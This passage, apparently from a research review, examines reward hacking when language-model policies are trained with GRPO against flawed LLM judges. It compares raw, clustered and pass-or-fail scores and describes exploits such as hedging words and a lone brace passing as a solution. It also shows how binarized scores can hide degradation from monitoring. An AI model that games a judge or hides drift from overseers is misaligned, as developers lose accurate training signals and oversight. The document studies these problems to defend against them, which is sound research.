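In the first training experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues gave judges a known flaw. They trained the judges on pairs of answers to prompts with precise instructions. In most pairs, one answer followed the instructions and the other did not. In the rest, both answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The hedging pairs made up 10% of the data for one judge and 20% for another.

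With the 20% judge, policies trained on raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as they hedged more and more. Late in training, one policy answered a riddle with "possibly" in sentence after sentence. Policies trained on clustered scores hedged only a little more than before and kept their ability to follow instructions. With the 10% judge, training on raw scores still did some harm, but instruction following didn't decline as clearly.

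Clipping, another simple treatment, cuts off the most extreme scores. It was less dependable, working well with the 10% judge but failing disastrously with the 20% judge. A developer who had tested it only on the 10% judge, which had the milder flaw, would have thought it safe.

The hedging experiment contradicts the strong claim that coarser scores give no protection. Both conditions used the same judge and the same starting policy, and a program could check whether the answers followed the instructions. However, the planted preference only favoured one answer over another of equal quality, which is the kind of flaw clustering was designed to address.

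### Four judges with flaws of their own

The second experiment used the four judges from the benchmark without planting anything. Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half from mathematics and instruction-following data sets and half from ordinary conversations with chatbots. They used two strengths of KL penalty (a deduction for moving away from the original policy) and repeated each setting three times. The gold score came from three test sets with checkable answers.

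That makes 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. Clustering did significantly better in 10 and significantly worse in none. The standard for significance was lenient, requiring only that error bars of one standard deviation did not overlap. With three runs per setting, chance alone would produce about one such result in each direction, so ten against none is still good evidence. The 24 comparisons are not independent, though, because each trained policy was evaluated on all three tests.

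The table shows average accuracy on MATH, the hardest of the three test sets for this policy. Before training, the policy scored 47.2%.

| Judge | Weaker penalty, raw | Weaker penalty, clustered | Stronger penalty, raw | Stronger penalty, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
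| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

Clustering helped most where raw scores had done the most damage, and added little where they had worked well. With ArmoRM, it recovered most of the lost accuracy under the stronger penalty, but the policy still ended up worse than before training.

The 33.4% for Skywork V2 reflects a collapse in one of the three clustered runs, in which the policy began answering the worked examples in its prompt instead of the actual question. The collapse made the spread between runs so large that an 18-point drop did not count as significant, so "none significantly worse" holds despite this failure. The same failure occurred with raw scores, so clustering may not have caused it.

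All of these runs used the same base model and training algorithm. Viswanathan and colleagues also warn that coarser scores may slow learning and so lower the best performance a policy can reach.

### Small gains and gains that cross the pass mark

Rounding the judge's score affects two kinds of exploit very differently. A small-gain exploit, such as a stylistic flourish, slightly raises the score of an answer that was already acceptable. A threshold-crossing exploit turns a fail into a pass, for example when the judge accepts a lone brace as a solution.

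Suppose a judge gives scores from 0 to 1, and a developer rounds them to pass or fail with a pass mark of 0.5. The table shows the advantage that GRPO gives an answer with an exploit in each of four groups of eight answers.

| The group | Effect of the exploit on the score | Advantage with decimal scores | Advantage with pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sound answers, four of them with a flourish | 0.62 to 0.64 | +0.94 | 0 |
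| Eight wrong answers, one with an exploit | 0.10 to 0.80 | +2.47 | +2.47 |
| Four good answers at 0.80 and four poor ones, one of the poor ones with a flourish | 0.49 to 0.51 | −0.84 | +0.72 |
| Four correct answers at 0.95 and four wrong ones, one of the wrong ones with an exploit | 0.10 to 0.70 | +0.24 | +0.72 |

In the first group, dividing by the spread turns a difference of 0.02 into a large advantage, and rounding the scores removes that difference completely. This is the original argument for coarser scores, and it holds for this group.

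In the second group, rounding makes no difference, because the size of the gap between scores doesn't matter when a group has only two different scores.

In the third and fourth groups, rounding does harm. A poor answer just below the pass mark needs only a superficial addition to pass, and it then gets the same reward as a good answer, although training with decimal scores would have discouraged it. In the last group, the decimal score ranks the exploit below the correct answers, and rounding removes that difference. The position of the pass mark therefore matters as much as the number of levels. If many of a policy's answers score just under the mark, small gains are enough to make them pass.

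Clustering would probably give similar results. A worthless answer that the judge confidently scores at 0.80 would join the top group or form its own group above honest failures. The judge's uncertainty helps only if it is high for the exploit, and it may be low for a judge that accepts a brace on most problems.

A judge that gives only two scores is already as coarse as it can be. Moya and colleagues used GRPO to train policies against pass-or-fail tests. At the start, 56% of the answers that passed were wrong. During training, the share of answers that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same happened in all five runs, each using only 320 sampled answers.

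Verma's practical advice fits this distinction. For a judge that is easy to exploit, Verma recommends graded scores only with safeguards and says "maybe" to pass-or-fail scores. Verma also advises testing the judge, before training, on handmade examples of good answers, bad answers and near misses. This can show whether a known trick adds 0.02 to a score or raises a wrong answer above the pass mark, but only for tricks somebody has thought of.

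### The comparison nobody seems to have published

*Echo-N1* (2025), which describes training a language model for empathetic conversation, comes closest to directly testing the effect of the score's resolution. The judge estimated the probability that the policy's reply was better than a reference reply. Earlier work had used this probability itself as the reward. When the developers converted it to discrete values instead, the policy did better and reward hacking began later.

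The report on *Echo-N1* concludes that discrete rewards are "intrinsically harder to exploit", but a delay in exploitation is not enough to show that. The delay could mean that coarse scores remove small gains and leave larger exploits for the policy to find later, or it could mean that the policy simply changed more slowly. The discrete rewards also produced better conversations, which is some evidence against the slower-change explanation.

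No published experiment seems to vary only the score's resolution, from continuous to pass or fail, while holding the judge, the policy and the sample budget fixed. Viswanathan and colleagues come close, but besides changing the number of levels, their clustering replaces the gaps between scores with ranks, draws new thresholds for every prompt and uses extra information about the judge's uncertainty. They also didn't use a judge known to pass worthless answers. The studies that did, by Lyu and colleagues and by Li, Wu and Liu, trained only on pass or fail.

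The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A developer could train identical copies of a policy with three different rewards: the probability that a language-model judge gives to "yes", that probability rounded to five levels, and the bare verdict. The developer would then count the exploits and measure real accuracy under each reward. The judge should have both kinds of flaw, since the worked example suggests that rounding would help with only one of them. Each reward would need many runs, because identical settings can produce exploitation in one run and none in the next.

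### A flat score slows everything

Coarser scores might also protect a policy by teaching it less. Razin and colleagues measure how well a judge separates a policy's likely answers by reward variance, which is the variance of the judge's scores over the answers the policy currently writes. They prove that the time $T$ needed to raise the average reward by a given amount satisfies

$$T \ge \frac{C}{V^{1/3}}$$

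where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start and $C$ depends on the size of the increase and on the model. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time.

The theorem applies to the average of any bounded quantity, including the judge's score and the gold score. One such quantity equals 1 for answers containing a certain exploit and 0 for all others. Its average is the share of answers containing the exploit, so the theorem also limits how fast the exploit can spread. A flat score therefore slows both the exploit and honest improvement.

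In their experiments, they used one reward model as the gold standard and trained a policy of 2.8 billion parameters on several proxy judges. One judge ranked every pair of answers exactly as the gold standard did but squeezed the scores together, which gave it a reward variance of 0.11. The others ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly and had variances from 0.31 to 0.63. The gold score rose much more slowly under the judge with the perfect ranking than under the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an inaccurate judge with a high variance even worked better than training on the gold score itself. With longer training, the gold score under inaccurate judges stops rising sooner and may fall.

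However, making a score coarser can increase its variance. If half of a policy's answers score 0.4 and half score 0.6, the variance is 0.01. Rounding these scores to 0 (fail) or 1 (pass) at a threshold of 0.5 raises the variance to 0.25. Pass-or-fail scores are flat only when nearly all answers pass or nearly all fail, because their variance is $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of answers the judge accepts.

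A strict pass mark can easily give every answer in a group the same score. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) compares eight ways of turning the same judge's assessments into a reward, using 6,000 answers written in groups of six. A rule that gave proportional credit rewarded 62% of the answers, while the pass-or-fail rule rewarded only 21 of the 6,000. At least 979 of the 1,000 groups therefore contained no pass, and the policy would have learned nothing from them under GRPO. The comparison uses one set of answers, so it does not show what eight separately trained policies would have learned.

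A policy trained on that pass-or-fail rule would rarely have been rewarded for small gains, but it would also have produced almost no correct answers to compete with an exploit that passed. The first such exploit would probably have been the only pass in its group, which is when GRPO gives a pass its largest advantage. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation on hard problems and none on easy ones, which suggests the danger is real.

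Rounding ignores small differences whatever their cause, so it can also hide improvements that a developer wants. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on a task where a model draws a box around an object in a photograph. The score is the area where the model's box and the correct one overlap, divided by the total area they cover. Policies trained on pass or fail, with a pass mark of either 0.5 or 0.75, matched a policy trained on the continuous score when judged at 0.5, where all succeeded about 78% of the time. At standards above their own pass mark they fell behind, and sampling more answers did not help. The training methods also differed, so the coarser score may not account for the whole gap. The score was also the true measure of quality, with no flaw for the policy to exploit.

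### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

In some experiments, a judge's errors seem to hardly matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on short Python problems, scoring each answer by the share of three tests it passed. They deliberately corrupted the test results, for instance by reversing every result for a whole group of answers with probability $p$.

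With 20% of groups reversed, accuracy late in training was within one percentage point of accuracy with clean scores. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the measured difference. Accuracy was about two points lower with 30% of groups reversed, and substantially lower with 40%.

The advantage formula explains much of this tolerance. Reversing every result in a group turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$, so the average advantage is

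$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

At $p = 0.2$ the policy still moves in the right direction on average, at 60% of the usual strength. Reversing the results of single answers did more harm than reversing whole groups. At a rate of 10%, peak accuracy was 86.4% with single-answer reversals, 89.1% with whole-group reversals and 90.0% with clean scores, although only two runs had single-answer errors.

These errors were random, and the program drew new ones each time a problem came up. No kind of answer benefits from them consistently, so a policy cannot learn to exploit them. An exploit works because the judge makes the same mistake every time, and Plesner and colleagues state that their random errors do not represent mistakes of that kind.

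They also replaced the tests with language-model judges, whose mistakes can be consistent. Each judge gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether the code would pass each test. Accuracy peaked at 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4% early in training and then fell to 65.2%, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. This looks like overoptimization under yes-or-no verdicts, but there was only one run per judge, and nobody identified a particular exploit.

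*Rate or Fate?* (2026) proposes that the effect of a judge's errors depends on the sign of $J$, the share of correct answers the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. When $J$ is positive, errors mainly slow learning, but when it is negative, training moves the policy toward wrong answers. In experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors, the boundary fell at $J = 0$, as predicted.

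A judge's overall acceptance rate for wrong answers doesn't show whether a policy can learn to exploit it, because that depends on whether the errors are concentrated in a recognizable pattern. Suppose a policy solves 17% of hard problems and the judge accepts 95% of correct answers. If the judge also accepts 63% of wrong answers of every kind, $J$ is 0.32. These errors slow learning, but honest attempts pass 68% of the time and a lone brace passes 63% of the time, so selection doesn't favor the brace. Now suppose the judge accepts the brace 63% of the time but rejects every other wrong answer. This judge is more accurate, and its $J$ is higher as long as the brace is rare. But honest attempts now pass only 16% of the time, so the brace passes almost four times as often and the policy can learn to produce it.

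### What a pass-or-fail record hides

Developers also use the judge's scores to watch for problems during training, and rounding the scores can hide some warning signs. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) works out which changes developers cannot see from passes and fails alone.

Suppose a judge has an internal score for the soundness of an argument, and an answer passes above 6. Four answers score 4, 5, 7 and 8. After some training, their distances from the pass mark have doubled, so they score 2, 4, 8 and 10. The two failing answers have become worse, but the record still shows two fails and two passes. In general, a stretch

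$$S' = \tau + d\,(S - \tau)$$

with pass mark $\tau$ and any positive $d$ changes no verdict. With several criteria, each can stretch by a different amount, and even the full pattern of agreement between the criteria stays the same.

Adding a third grade reveals such a stretch. If answers between 3 and 6 count as "partly met", the first answer in the example drops from "partly met" to "not met". Cole proves that if the internal scores follow a normal distribution, two fixed thresholds are enough to rule out any such stretch, so finer scales add nothing in this respect.

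To test this, Cole had a 27-billion-parameter language model grade answers to mathematics and science problems on seven criteria, then stretched the scores for one criterion at a time by a factor of 1.5. None of the 14 stretches changed the pass-or-fail record. With three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 answers detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the test used the exact distributions before and after the change, which a developer would have to estimate.

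Three grades still leave some changes hidden. If a style of writing raises all the criteria in the same proportions as real improvement does, the grades look the same in both cases. Cole constructed two hypothetical policies that had identical grades but differed by 18 percentage points in predicted accuracy. A developer could not distinguish them with a continuous score either, and so needs outside evidence, such as checked answers or a second judge.

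All of these hidden changes were constructed. Cole searched four times for natural ones among answers that policies had written, and found none that met the criteria. The closest one lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, short of the required 5, and left visible traces in the grades. In ten runs that deliberately rewarded presentation over soundness, the grades also changed in ways that ordinary improvement could not explain. The statistical model fitted mathematics and science only approximately and failed on medical questions, and no human checked the judge's grades.

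Training should also rarely produce a pure stretch. A change that alters no verdict alters no reward, so a policy trained on pass or fail gains nothing by it, and the change would have to arise as a side effect of something else. The more likely problem with a pass-or-fail record is a late warning, when failing answers get worse for some time before any verdict changes.

Cole recommends rewarding the policy with three grades instead of two. A developer who prefers pass-or-fail rewards because they remove small gains could still have the judge produce grades, save them for monitoring, and round them to pass or fail only when calculating the reward.
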